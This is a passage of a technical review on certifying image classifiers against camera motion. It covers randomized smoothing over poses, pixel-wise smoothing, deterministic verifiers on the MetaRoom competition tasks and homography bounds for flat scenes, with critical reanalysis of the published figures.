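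Part of the gain comes from generally better recognition. Before any smoothing, augmentation raised accuracy on unmoved images by 8 points for ResNet-18 and 15 for ResNet-50. With only 500 training poses, extra views of the same objects would help even if the camera never moved in use. The rest of the gain, about 7 to 9 points, comes from greater stability around the test pose.

The figures depend heavily on how the networks were trained. A later comparison by the same group used differently trained networks, and camera motion smoothing certified only 49.1% of images over 1 cm of forward or backward motion, a tenth of the range in the table.

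### Model size

Without augmentation, ResNet-50 did worse than ResNet-18, although it has about twice as many parameters. Across the six axes, ResNet-18 certified 505 of 720 results and ResNet-50 certified 440. A network with more parameters can more easily memorise a small training set, and the ResNet-50 networks were also less accurate on unmoved images.

With augmentation the difference disappeared, and both networks certified 616 of 720. ResNet-50 did better for vertical motion and yaw, worse for sideways motion, and the same on the other axes. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger networks with augmentation tend to be more certifiably robust, because the curves for ResNet-50 are higher at larger radii on most axes. Their table does not support this at a radius of σ. Two network sizes and one training run per setting are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

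### Why the axes differ

The next table shows whether certified accuracy is lowest where the motion changes the picture most. For each motion range, it gives how far the object moves in the picture at the range's limit and how many images count toward benign accuracy but not certified accuracy.

| Motion | Change to the object in the picture | Images lost, ResNet-18 | Images lost, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
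| Forwards or backwards, 0.1 m | half a pixel wider or narrower | 3 | 6 |
| Sideways, 5 cm | moves 7 pixels | 8 | 19 |
| Up or down, 5 cm | moves 7 pixels | 9 | 6 |
| Roll, 7° | turns by 7°, moves about 2 pixels | 9 | 8 |
| Pitch, 2.5° | moves 17 pixels | 10 | 9 |
| Yaw, 2.5° | moves 17 pixels | 1 | 3 |

Forward motion hardly changes the picture and, as expected, causes few failures. Its certified accuracy is among the lowest only because the networks for this axis were less accurate to begin with. ResNet-50's certified accuracy is 81.7% because it misclassified 16 of the 120 images at the original pose and failed on another 6 because of motion.

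Yaw moves the object furthest, yet the fewest images lose certification under it, probably because it shifts the whole picture together. A ResNet averages its features over the picture before choosing a class, so it depends little on where an object appears. Sideways motion moves the object less than half as far, but parallax also changes the object's surroundings. This could explain why more images lose certification than under yaw. However, vertical motion has the same parallax, and ResNet-50 lost only 6 certified images under it, compared with 19 under sideways motion.

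Equal pitch and yaw angles shift the object by the same number of pixels, but the picture is 160 pixels wide and only 90 high. The objects also stand 10 cm above the point that the training cameras face. If the test cameras face the same point, the object appears about 14 pixels above the centre of the picture, and tilting the camera down by 4.6 degrees pushes the middle of the object out of the frame. With a σ of 2.5 degrees, about 3% of random pitches tilt the camera down at least that far. Yaw would have to reach nearly 12 degrees to push the object out, which almost never occurs.

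Losing 3% of the views has little effect on certification at a radius of σ, where about 130 of 1,000 votes can be wrong. At 2σ, only 12 can be wrong, so the same loss prevents certification for most images. The shape of the frame can therefore explain why certified accuracy drops quickly beyond σ for pitch but not for yaw. It cannot explain the equally quick drop for vertical motion, because the camera would have to rise or sink by more than 4σ for the object to leave the frame.

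Several networks per axis, or one network tested on all six axes, would be needed to separate the effect of the axis from random variation in training. Knowing which objects lost their certificates would also help.

### Accuracy without motion

Unlike smoothing over pixel noise, smoothing over camera motion barely lowered benign accuracy in MetaRoom. Across the twelve networks with augmentation, the total number of correctly labelled unmoved images fell from 1,325 to 1,323 out of 1,440. Six networks labelled one to three more images correctly, and six labelled one to four fewer. The vote over nearby poses can correct a mistake that the network makes only at the original pose, such as one caused by where an edge falls on the pixel grid.

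Hu and colleagues observe that smoothing mostly raised benign accuracy for rotations and lowered it for translations. This holds in five of six cases for each kind of motion, but the changes are small. The pattern does not hold for the networks without augmentation, where smoothing raised accuracy in four of six cases for translations and two of six for rotations.

Smoothing helped more clearly under motion. At the worst of 100 poses, it raised accuracy for 11 of the 12 networks with augmentation, and the average gain across all 12 was nearly 6 points. The largest gain, from 63.3% to 80.0%, was for the ResNet-50 with sideways motion. The exception was the ResNet-18 under pitch, which classified two fewer images correctly with smoothing, although Hu and colleagues write that smoothing helped on every axis.

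### The robot-arm experiment

Hu and colleagues also tried smoothing on their real robot arm, a Kinova Gen3. The six objects had different shapes, including a star, an oval and a trapezoid. They had trained the ResNet-50 without augmentation on 2,500 images per object, taken from 35 to 45 cm away.

The smoothed classifier and the ordinary network were both tested at ten camera poses within 1.25 cm or 2.5 degrees of each of 114 original poses. The smoothed classifier made each prediction by a vote over ten random motions, with σ equal to half the range. The table gives the share of original poses for which each classifier was right at all ten nearby poses.

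| Motion | Ordinary network | Smoothed classifier | Extra poses correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways | 76.3% | 78.9% | 3 |
| Up or down | 78.1% | 81.6% | 4 |
| Forwards or backwards | 79.8% | 82.5% | 3 |
| Pitch | 77.1% | 77.2% | 0 |
| Yaw | 74.6% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Roll | 82.5% | 83.3% | 1 |

For pitch, both percentages correspond to 88 of the 114 poses and differ only in rounding. The other gains are one to four poses, and a difference this small on any single axis could easily be chance. None of the six results got worse, which suggests a real but small benefit, though all six come from the same network and poses. Hu and colleagues did not report the smoothed classifier's accuracy without motion, so it is unknown how much smoothing lowers that accuracy on the robot.

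The paper attributes the modest gains to the small motions, but the translations were not small in their effect on the image. At a distance of 40 cm, a sideways shift of 1.25 cm changes the direction to the object by 1.8 degrees, compared with 1 degree for a 5 cm shift in MetaRoom. The small number of samples may also have limited the gains, since a vote of ten samples can pick the wrong class when the classes' true shares are close.

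The experiment produced no certificates, so it is evidence only that smoothing makes a classifier steadier. Certifying the tested range of two σ would require the arm to take at least 201 pictures around each pose for the vote count, and the network to give all of them the same label.

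## Adding noise to pixels instead of moving the camera

Camera motion smoothing needs views from random camera poses, both to certify an image and for every prediction the smoothed classifier makes. Hu and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid this "camera shaking", so they proposed pixel-wise smoothing. It adds random noise to the pixels, as ordinary randomized smoothing does, and represents the motion by a dense series of images along the camera's path.

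A single ball of images large enough to contain every moved view would also contain pictures of other objects. Pixel-wise smoothing instead uses thousands of small balls, each centred on one view. Each ball has a radius of about 1, so none contains the picture with the orange erased, which was 12.1 away in the earlier example.

The main practical advantage is that, after certification, a robot can classify a photograph without a map, an estimate of its pose or extra camera movements, because the noise is added to the photograph itself. Only computing the certificate requires views from other poses.

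### Certifying a path frame by frame

Suppose the picture shows the rubber duck and the range is 10 mm forwards or backwards. The method has four steps.

1. Space N camera poses evenly over the range and compute the image at each one. These images are the frames.
2. For each frame, run the base classifier on many noisy copies (10,000 in the experiments) and calculate the certified radius for pixel noise. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
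3. Calculate M, an upper bound on the distance from any image between two neighbouring frames to the nearer of the two.
4. If the vote is "duck" at every frame and M is less than R, certify the whole range.

Every view in the range then lies inside the ball around some frame, as in Li and colleagues' method for rotated and scaled pictures. The calculation of M is different for camera motion.

The error probabilities of the thousands of certificates do not add up. If the label changes somewhere in the range, at least one frame has a true radius no larger than M. A false certificate requires that frame to pass its test by chance. The probability of this is at most the error probability chosen for one frame, however many frames there are.

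### Why the bound contains a factor of one half

The pixels of a projected image change colour in jumps as the camera moves. Hu and colleagues (2024) use the term "consistent camera motion interval" for the set of camera poses at which a given 3D point supplies a pixel's colour. If frames are spaced no further apart than the shortest such interval, no point can appear in a pixel and disappear again between two frames. Each pixel therefore changes at most once between neighbouring frames, so its colour in any image between them matches its colour in one of the two.

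Let a and b be neighbouring frames and y an image between them. Where y has the same value as a, it differs from b by the full difference between the frames, and the other way round. Each value therefore contributes its squared difference to exactly one of the two distances, so

‖y − a‖² + ‖y − b‖² = ‖a − b‖².

The smaller of the two terms on the left is at most half the total, so the nearer frame is at most ‖a − b‖/√2 away. This gives the condition for a certificate:

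max over neighbouring frames of √(½ · ‖a − b‖²) < (σ/2) · min over frames of (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Suppose 20 pixels change between two frames, each by 0.2 in all three colour values. The distance between the frames is √(60 × 0.04) ≈ 1.55, and M is 1.10. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.10 requires a lower bound of about 0.986 on the vote share. Without the factor of one half, the radius would have to be 1.55 and the lower bound about 0.999.

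The same bound holds for a camera whose pixels change gradually, if each pixel value in the in-between image lies between that pixel's values in the two frames. If a value is p away from one frame and q away from the other, the frames differ by p + q at that pixel, and p² + q² is never more than (p + q)². A real sensor could therefore satisfy the bound if no pixel brightened and darkened again between frames, although sensor noise would break this condition.

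### How fine the frames have to be

For 10 mm of forward or backward motion, the method needed 3,500 frames on average, spaced 6 micrometres apart. The MetaRoom benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* uses radii such as 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees, each less than twice the spacing between frames. The spacing is so fine because it depends on the shortest interval in which any point stays visible. With 14,400 pixels and a large point cloud, some point is always visible only for an instant before a nearer one replaces it.

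In practice, Hu and colleagues (2024) chose the spacing from a quantile of over 99% across the pixels, rather than from the true shortest interval, to avoid redundant frames. If this leaves up to 1% of the pixels uncovered, as many as 144 pixels in a MetaRoom image could change more than once between frames, and the bound may not hold for them. A pixel whose in-between colour differs by 0.5 from both frames in all three values adds 0.75 to the squared distance from each frame. Four such pixels at the same pose would put the image at least 1.7 from both frames, but the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5 is about 1.6.

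The published certificates are therefore not strict proofs, though few are likely to be false. A certificate would be false only if the affected pixels took on stray colours at the same moment. Doubling the number of frames to 7,000 also did not reduce the number of images that passed.

The definition also has a flaw. It measures an interval from a point's first appearance in a pixel to its last, even if another point hides it in between. When the camera slides sideways, it must move 15 mm for a point on the far wall to cross one pixel, but only 7 mm for a point on the object. The wall point can appear for a micrometre of camera motion, disappear behind the object point and reappear later. Its interval then counts as 15 mm, but frames taken just before and after the first appearance would miss it. This can happen where an object is thin or the point cloud has gaps. Measuring each unbroken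 appearance separately would repair the lemma but require more frames.

### The Lipschitz version

The second version of the method estimates the intervals from how fast points move across the picture. A point moves at most L pixels per metre of camera motion, where L is the Lipschitz constant of its projected position. If the point travels a distance d within a pixel while visible there, it stays visible for at least d/L metres of camera motion. For a point 2.8 m away and a sideways shift, L is 386/2.8, or 138 pixels per metre, so a point that travels half a pixel while visible stays visible for at least 3.6 mm of camera motion. The argument assumes that the point keeps moving in the same direction.

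Since d/L never exceeds the interval, the certificate remains valid, but forward motion needs 5,100 frames instead of 3,500. For sideways motion, a point's speed is constant, so d/L equals the interval and both versions should need the same number of frames. The paper reports 3,100 without d/L and 5,000 with it, so the program presumably uses a coarser estimate than the formula, such as one top speed for all points. The Lipschitz version does not improve accuracy and is mainly useful as a step towards the third version.

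### Working from a single frame

The third version chooses the spacing using only the points visible from the original pose, such as those in one picture from a depth camera, so it doesn't need a complete point cloud. Other points may come into view as the camera moves, and the method needs a lower bound on how long they stay in view.

For this, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that the scene is δ-convex. This means that at every camera pose in the range, each unseen point has a seen point within δ pixels of it, horizontally and vertically, that is no further from the camera.

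Distant points move more slowly across the picture during a translation, so the speeds of the seen points also limit those of the unseen ones, up to a correction C. This correction is zero for sideways and vertical motion. For forward motion it is δ divided by the smallest depth of any seen point after the camera has moved as far forward as the range allows. For roll with square pixels it is δ itself, and for pitch and yaw it also depends on the points' positions. The permitted spacing is then

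(d − 2δ)/(L + C),

where d is the shortest distance that any seen point travels while it supplies a pixel's colour, and L is the highest speed of any seen point.

The spacing is positive only if 2δ is less than d. At the reported frame spacing for sideways motion, a point on the object moves less than a thousandth of a pixel from one frame to the next. If d is about that small, δ must be even smaller, and the MetaRoom scene probably does not meet such a strict condition. A sideways shift of 5 mm uncovers a strip of wall about a third of a pixel wide beside the orange, and points in the middle of the strip are more than a tenth of a pixel from any point seen before. Yaw causes a larger violation, since turning by 0.25 degrees brings nearly two new columns of pixels into the picture.

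The definition guarantees a nearby seen point at each pose, but the proof also assumes that the same seen point is near the unseen point both when the unseen point enters the pixel and when it leaves.

A single depth picture also cannot supply the frames that the first step needs at each of about 5,900 poses, including any surfaces that were hidden at the start. Someone without a full map would have to photograph the scene at positions 3 micrometres apart, which is far beyond the precision of an ordinary robot arm. This version therefore needs less information to choose the spacing, but computing the certificate still requires all the frames. Hu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that it still needs a prior point cloud and the convexity assumption, and that they have not validated it in the real world.

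### Frames, accuracy and time

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 and 10 mm of forward or backward motion. The denoiser is a diffusion model. It does not help camera motion smoothing because that method adds no pixel noise.

| Method | Frames | Certified without denoiser | Certified with denoiser | Time per image without denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise, exact intervals | 3,500 | 22.3% | 39.2% | 173 s |
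| Pixel-wise, Lipschitz | 5,100 | 22.3% | 39.2% | 280 s |
| Pixel-wise, single frame | 5,900 | 23.1% | 40.0% | 480 s |
| Camera motion smoothing | 10,000 | 49.1% | – | 2,086 s |

The three pixel-wise versions certify nearly the same images, as expected, because they differ only in the number of frames. On the other axes, the exact version uses a similar number of frames, between 3,100 and 3,800. The motion ranges there are 5 mm for sideways and vertical motion, 0.7 degrees for roll, and 0.25 degrees for pitch and yaw. All of these ranges are a tenth of those in the 2022 experiments.

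The reported time for pixel-wise smoothing, a twelfth of that for camera motion smoothing, probably leaves out part of the work. Camera motion smoothing took 0.21 seconds per sample, most of it presumably for projecting the point cloud. At that rate, projecting 3,500 frames would take about 730 seconds, more than four times the total reported for pixel-wise smoothing, so the frames must have been ready beforehand. Including them would bring the total to about 900 seconds, or 43% of the time for camera motion smoothing. One can reuse either these frames or views from random poses to certify several networks.

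Pixel-wise smoothing also replaces projections with passes through the network. With 10,000 noisy copies of each of 3,500 frames, an image would need 35 million passes, or 200,000 per second over the reported time. That rate is implausible for a ResNet-50 on one graphics card, so the program probably stops early. Li and colleagues describe a procedure that draws samples in batches, moves on to the next frame once the lower bound on the radius exceeds M, and abandons the image as soon as one frame fails. If the program works this way, the many images that receive no certificate lower the average time.

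The times in the table are for the version without a denoiser. With a denoiser, every noisy copy must also pass through a diffusion model, which is much larger than the classifier. The version with the higher accuracy is therefore not the one with the shorter time.

### How much noise to add

The table shows certified accuracy (in per cent) at three noise levels for the ResNet-50 without a denoiser.

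| Motion and range | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards, 10 mm | 19.8 | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Sideways, 5 mm | 0.0 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| Up or down, 5 mm | 5.8 | 18.3 | 11.7 |
| Roll, 0.7° | 0.0 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| Pitch, 0.25° | 4.2 | 14.2 | 11.7 |
| Yaw, 0.25° | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.8 |

(For pitch at σ = 0.5, the paper gives 18.3% in another place.)

With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of about 0.8, which is usually too small to cover the gap between frames. The radius is often large enough for forward motion, which changes the picture least. With σ = 0.75, the certified radii are larger, but the network correctly classifies fewer of the noisy pictures. Certified accuracy for rotated ImageNet pictures also rose and then fell as σ increased.

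Pixel noise lowers accuracy more than camera motion does. At σ = 0.75, the ResNet-50 smoothed with pixel noise labelled 30.8% of unmoved images correctly, compared with 86.7% for the ResNet-50 smoothed over forward motion in Hu and colleagues (2022). When Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the pixel-noise classifier at 100 poses within 100 mm forwards or backwards, 25.8% of images stayed correct at all of them, 5 points fewer than without motion. Yaw had a larger effect, with 31.6% of images correct at the original pose and 11.7% correct at every tested pose within 2.5 degrees.

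Recent results on face images show the same drawback at σ = 0.5. Niazi and colleagues certified networks that label each pixel of a face as belonging to an eye, a lip or another part. Certified pixel accuracy was 26.87% with ordinary pixel noise and 84.27% with noise added only along the directions in which similar faces vary. The ordinary noise first removed fine features such as eyes and lips, then broader regions of the face.

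### How many frames to use

More frames make neighbouring images more alike, which reduces M. For yaw of up to 0.25 degrees, 8.3% of images passed the check with 1,000 frames, 14.2% with 3,000 and 15.0% with 5,000 to 7,000. For 10 mm of forward motion, the share that passed rose from 18.3% with 1,000 frames to 23.1% with 7,000. The runs with the fewest frames did not meet the spacing condition, so passing the check in those runs did not give an image a valid certificate.

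Adding frames helps less and less because the remaining failures have other causes. Some images are misclassified under noise however closely the frames are spaced. Closer spacing also cannot separate pixels that change at the same pose, as may happen when a column of points on a flat wall crosses a pixel boundary together.

A larger network did not help either. With σ = 0.5, ResNet-101 certified 15.0% over 10 mm of forward motion, compared with 22.3% for ResNet-50. It also did worse on every other axis except pitch, where the two tied. Hu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to overfitting.

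### What the 80% refers to

Hu and colleagues (2024) report in their abstract "approximately 80% certified accuracy" with only 30% of the projected frames. The 80% is their method's certified accuracy divided by that of camera motion smoothing. For 10 mm of forward motion, their method certified 39.2% of the test images and camera motion smoothing certified 49.1%. For 20 mm, the figures were 30.0% and 47.5%, a ratio of 63%.

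The baseline of 49.1% is surprisingly low, since camera motion smoothing certified 81.7% over 100 mm in 2022, and a certificate for 100 mm also covers 10 mm. The difference comes from the networks. In 2022, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each axis from scratch on clean images. For the 2024 comparison, they fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs on a mixture of moved images for all six axes. They also added Gaussian noise to the training images, because pixel-wise smoothing needs a network that can classify noisy images.

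They then used the same base classifiers for camera motion smoothing to keep the comparison fair, so a network trained on noisy images had to classify clean ones. Pre-training and a wider variety of motions would normally help, so the pixel noise in training is the most likely cause of the drop, though no experiment tests this separately. The small loss between 10 mm and 20 mm, from 49.1% to 47.5%, also suggests that the network misclassified about half of the images before the camera moved.

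The headline comparison also does not hold the network fixed, so it does not isolate the effect of the smoothing method. The 39.2% comes from a different base classifier, fine-tuned for one epoch and combined with the denoiser. With the shared classifier and no denoiser, the figures are 22.3% and 49.1%, a ratio of 45%. If each method uses a network suited to it, the best available figures are 39.2% and at least 81.7%, a ratio of at most 48%.

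The frame counts also need correcting. The baseline used 10,000 random views per image in 2024, but the 2022 results used only 1,100. Compared with pixel-wise smoothing, camera motion smoothing has certified about twice as many images, across a range ten times as wide, with less than a third of the frames. The published results do not show that pixel-wise smoothing is more efficient. Its stronger advantage is that the robot can classify from a single photograph.

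### Longer ranges and more axes

The required spacing depends mainly on the scene, so the number of frames grows in proportion to the range. At the spacing used for 10 mm, a range of 100 mm would take about 35,000 frames with the exact version and 59,000 with the single-frame version. The paper reports certified accuracy at 100 mm (14.2% with σ = 0.5 and no denoiser) but no frame count. For camera motion smoothing, the number of random views depends on the required vote share, not directly on the range. Extrapolating from 10 mm, the exact version of pixel-wise smoothing needs fewer frames than a camera motion smoothing baseline of 10,000 views only for ranges below about 29 mm, and fewer than a baseline of 1,100 views only below about 3 mm.

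Pixel-wise smoothing has no maximum radius. A vote over 1,000 sampled camera motions can certify a radius of at most 2.6σ, whereas pixel-wise smoothing can extend its chain of frames for as long as the network recognises the object. This may be why its certified accuracy fell fairly slowly, from 22.3% to 14.2%, when the range of motion grew tenfold.

The theorems of Hu and colleagues (2024) cover motion along or about one axis at a time. Adding axes takes much more computation, since a grid with 3,500 poses along each of two axes has over 12 million frames. The factor of one half would also need a new proof, because a pose between grid points has four neighbouring frames instead of two.

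### A joint guarantee against motion and tampering

Pixel-wise smoothing can also protect a moved image that someone has tampered with. The following derivation applies the triangle inequality to the certificate. Let R again be the smallest certified radius among the frames and M the bound on the distance to the nearest frame. Suppose the camera moves to any pose in the range and takes the image y, and an intruder then adds a change e to its pixels. Some frame a is at most M away from y, so

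‖y + e − a‖ ≤ ‖y − a‖ + ‖e‖ ≤ M + ‖e‖.

If ‖e‖ is less than R − M (the unused part of the noise radius), the altered image is still inside the ball around a and gets the same label. Unlike a certificate from camera motion smoothing, the noise certificate therefore covers tampering below that size at every pose in the range.

In the example with 20 changing pixels, M was 1.10. If the lowest vote share at any frame is at least 0.995, R is 0.5 × 2.58 = 1.29, which leaves a margin of 0.19 for tampering. An intruder could change one colour value by 49 steps out of 255, or about 2,400 values by one step each, without changing the label. Spacing the frames more closely would reduce M and increase this margin.

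Li and colleagues published the same idea for flat images, replacing M with M + r to cover an additional L2 change of size r. On CIFAR-10, they certified 70.2% of images against rotations of up to 10 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 10%. Also allowing an L2 change of up to 0.05 reduced this to 64.2%. On ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and brightness changes of up to 20%, the same L2 allowance lowered certified accuracy from 26.8% to 26.6%.

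Hu and colleagues (2024) did not measure joint accuracy on MetaRoom, but it would be at most their certified accuracy for motion alone, and lower wherever R exceeds M only slightly. The allowance is small compared with ordinary differences between images. Changing every value in a MetaRoom image by one step out of 255 moves the image by 0.8, four times the allowance in the example. The joint guarantee can therefore cover a faint or localised change, but not the overall difference between a rendered view and a real photograph.

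## Deterministic guarantees without random sampling

Both kinds of smoothing count votes in a random sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being false. Deterministic verification instead bounds the value of every pixel over the whole range of motion, then calculates what the network can output for pixels within those bounds. If the correct class always scores highest, the certificate is certain to hold, provided that the assumptions about the scene are true and the program has no bugs.

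### What more confidence costs

In the workshop paper *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and Zhao object that smoothing produces false positive certificates, which they consider unacceptable where safety is critical. At the 99% confidence that Hu and colleagues (2022) used, the procedure overstates the radius for at most one image in a hundred, on average. A fleet of robots that certified a million images a day could therefore produce up to 10,000 overstated radii a day, on average.

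Most of these errors would be small. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 votes for "duck" certified 11.5 cm of forward or backward motion. The correct radius would be only 10.4 cm if the true vote share were 0.85, but a share of 0.85 produces 900 or more votes only about twice in a million attempts. An overstated radius also does harm only if the camera moves to a distance between the true radius and the stated one and the classifier fails there.

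Raising the confidence level also reduces the certified radius only modestly. With 1,000 samples, lowering the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million reduces the largest possible radius from about 2.6σ to 2.2σ, and one in a billion reduces it to 2.0σ. At one in a million, the duck's radius falls from 11.5 cm to 10.3 cm, and certifying a radius of σ takes about 895 votes instead of 870. The fleet could expect at most one overstated radius a day at that error rate.

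The objection is therefore a weak argument against sampling, though a good one against 99% confidence. A better reason for deterministic verification is that it certifies the ordinary network, so the guarantee applies when a robot runs that network once on each photograph, without a vote over moved or noisy copies.

### From pixel bounds to a proof

Suppose a camera yaws through a small range of angles. As an edge passes, pixel a brightens from 0.2 to 0.6 and pixel b darkens from 0.6 to 0.2. The network's score for "duck" exceeds its score for any other class by a + b − 0.5. A proof of robustness has to show that this lead stays above zero throughout the range.

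The simplest method gives each pixel an interval. Both pixels then lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and the lead could be as low as 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But the two pixels are never dark at the same time. Linear bounds keep track of this by limiting each pixel with a function of κ, such as

a ≥ 0.15 + 0.4κ  and  b ≥ 0.55 − 0.4κ.

Adding them cancels κ and gives a + b ≥ 0.7, so the lead is at least 0.2 and "duck" wins throughout the range.

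A real network has many layers, and most of them contain ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. If an input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the tightest straight line above the unit's output rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, the line allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. This looseness accumulates across layers, and the final bounds may be too loose to prove anything.

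Verifiers reduce the slack by splitting the problem. They treat the negative and positive inputs of one unit as separate cases, because the unit is exactly linear in each, and discard a case once the bounds settle it. This procedure, called branch and bound, can settle every case given enough time, but each split can double the number of cases. A verifier is complete if it always reaches an answer eventually, and sound if it never proves a false statement.

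Hu, Liu and Zhao applied this approach to camera motion in 2023 and described their method as the first deterministic defence of its kind. Using images from a dense point cloud, they divide the range of poses finely enough to cover every pixel's changes, then bound the pixel values by linear programming. Existing verifiers can then check the classifier against these bounds. On MetaRoom, they report that the method needs less computation than smoothing at small radii. Durand and colleagues group this paper with the two smoothing papers under "pixel-wise smoothing", although it does not use smoothing.

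### MetaRoom as a competition task

Verifier developers compare their programs every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). According to the *MetaRoom Dataset* page, the competition has included MetaRoom tasks since 2023. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the tasks and give the results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

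The networks have four or six convolutional layers and between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters. They classify images of 56 by 32 pixels, which have an eighth as many pixels as the images in the smoothing experiments. The camera either moves along its line of sight, by distances such as 0.00001 m, or yaws, by angles such as 0.00025 degrees. If the small images show the same view as the larger ones, a yaw of that size moves the object by less than a thousandth of a pixel. The images still change, because z-buffering makes colours change abruptly at particular poses.

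Each task gives every pixel a fixed interval instead of a linear function of the pose, so it discards the links between pixels that helped in the example above. At such small radii few pixels change, so this loss matters less. The table shows how six verifiers did on the 100 tasks. The organisers limited the total time to six hours per benchmark, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes per task.

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted with a counterexample | Not settled |
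|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| NNV | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| CORA | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| nnenum | 50 | 1 | 49 |

The networks classify the unmoved images in these tasks correctly, so the figure of 94 out of 100 is not a certified accuracy of 94%. It shows that current verifiers can handle almost all tasks with networks and motions of this size.

Proofs for many short intervals can be combined to cover a longer range. At these radii, covering movement of up to 10 mm forwards or backwards would take 1,000 intervals, and covering up to 2.5 degrees of yaw to either side would take 10,000. If each proof took a few seconds, the 10 mm range would take hours. But one failed interval leaves a gap in the range, so the success rate per interval has to be far higher than 94% unless the failures are concentrated in a few images.

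### Wrong answers from verifiers

A deterministic certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes it. VNN-COMP 2025 included 50 tasks, under the name SoundnessBench, in which the designers had hidden an input that breaks the property. Every "proved" on these tasks is therefore a mistake. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 hidden inputs. (The α,β-CROWN team designed the tasks.)

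Rounding can also change a result. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. So they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, two of PyRAT's 97 MetaRoom proofs counted as wrong.

Under the tolerant scoring, CORA gave 20 wrong answers and 1,854 right ones across all the main benchmarks. That is about 1%, the error rate that Hu and colleagues (2022) accepted for smoothing, although 18 of the 20 came from tasks built to provoke mistakes. α,β-CROWN and nnenum gave no wrong answers. Repeating the sampling corrects an unlucky vote in smoothing, but a bug in a verifier produces the same wrong proof every time until somebody finds it. It would help to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check,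 which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

### Moving the camera in front of a flat scene

The MetaRoom tasks need a point cloud because a single photograph does not record depth. Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, avoid the point cloud by assuming that the scene is flat, which is nearly true of runways, road markings and traffic signs. Once the position of the flat surface is known, it determines the depth of every pixel.

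Suppose a point has coordinates P relative to the original camera and RP + t relative to the moved one. (R and t here describe how the scene moves relative to the camera, the reverse of the camera's own motion.) All points of the plane satisfy nᵀP + d = 0, where the vector n is perpendicular to the plane and d sets its distance. Then −nᵀP/d equals 1, and multiplying t by it changes nothing:

RP + t = RP − t · (nᵀP)/d = (R − t nᵀ/d) P.

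The new coordinates are now a fixed matrix times the old ones. Let K be the matrix that converts coordinates into pixels, using the focal length f and the principal point. The mapping from old pixels to new ones is

H = K (R − (1/d) · t nᵀ) K⁻¹.

This 3 by 3 matrix is the homography. Applying it means multiplying it by the pixel position (u, v, 1) and dividing the first two components of the result by the third.

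For example, if a sign faces the camera from 10 m away and the camera moves 0.1 m to the right, the homography shifts every point of the sign to the left by f × 0.1/10, or 3.9 pixels at MetaRoom's focal length of 386 pixels. For a level camera above flat ground, moving sideways shears the image of the ground, and moving up or down stretches it vertically. Moving forwards has a more complicated effect, which Durand and colleagues note differs from zooming in.

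Translations require the distance to the plane, such as the camera's height above a runway. Rotations do not, because t is zero and the plane drops out of the formula. With yaw by an angle ψ, a pixel at (u, v) in the new picture shows what was previously at

u₀ = c_x + f · (f sin ψ + (u − c_x) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − c_x) sin ψ)
v₀ = c_y + f · (v − c_y) / (f cos ψ − (u − c_x) sin ψ).

The shift varies slightly across the image. At the MetaRoom focal length, one degree of yaw moves the picture by 6.7 pixels at the centre and by 6.9 pixels at 60 columns to the right. The formula is undefined where its denominator is zero, but in the experiments that happens only at 72 degrees or more.

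### Bounds that no view can cross

The position (u₀, v₀) usually falls between pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation. The resulting value of one pixel, G(ψ), can follow an irregular curve as ψ changes. In an example with a stop sign, one pixel goes from black through white to grey between 0 and 10 degrees. A single straight line fits such a curve poorly, so Durand and colleagues use piecewise-linear bounds, each made of two lines. They extended a method that Batten and colleagues developed for flat rotations and similar transformations.

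The lower bound for one pixel takes three steps, and the upper bound works the same way.

1. Split the range in two, calculate G at sample angles in each part, and fit a line below the samples that is as close to them as possible.
2. Find the largest amount by which the lines could rise above the curve anywhere in the range, including between the samples.
3. Lower the lines by that amount.

The second step is what makes the bound sound. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. If the line exceeds the curve by J₁ at one end of an interval of length w and by J₂ at the other, then it exceeds the curve by at most

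(J₁ + J₂)/2 + L·w/2

anywhere inside. Suppose the excess is 0.02 at one end and zero at the other, L is 0.1 per degree and the interval is one degree long. The excess is then at most 0.06. Halving the interval reduces the second term from 0.05 to 0.025, so the program keeps halving until it knows the largest excess to within a chosen error, which was 0.01 in the main experiments.

The guarantee depends on L being large enough to account for both the slope of the curve and the slope of the fitted line. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their code because it had left out the slope of the line and a term in the interpolation. If L is too small, the program can underestimate the excess, and a bound it treats as sound may cross the curve. The errata list no change to the published results. They also leave an error uncorrected in the formula for sideways motion, which divides c_y by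 the focal length, while the matrix printed above it divides c_y by the camera's height. If the program contains the same error, the sideways results are for a slightly different motion.

A modified version of the verifier VENUS then searches for an image that lies within the bounds for every pixel and changes the label. The search is complete, but the bounds may include images that no camera could take. A failed proof can therefore mean either that the network fails at some pose or that the bounds were too loose.

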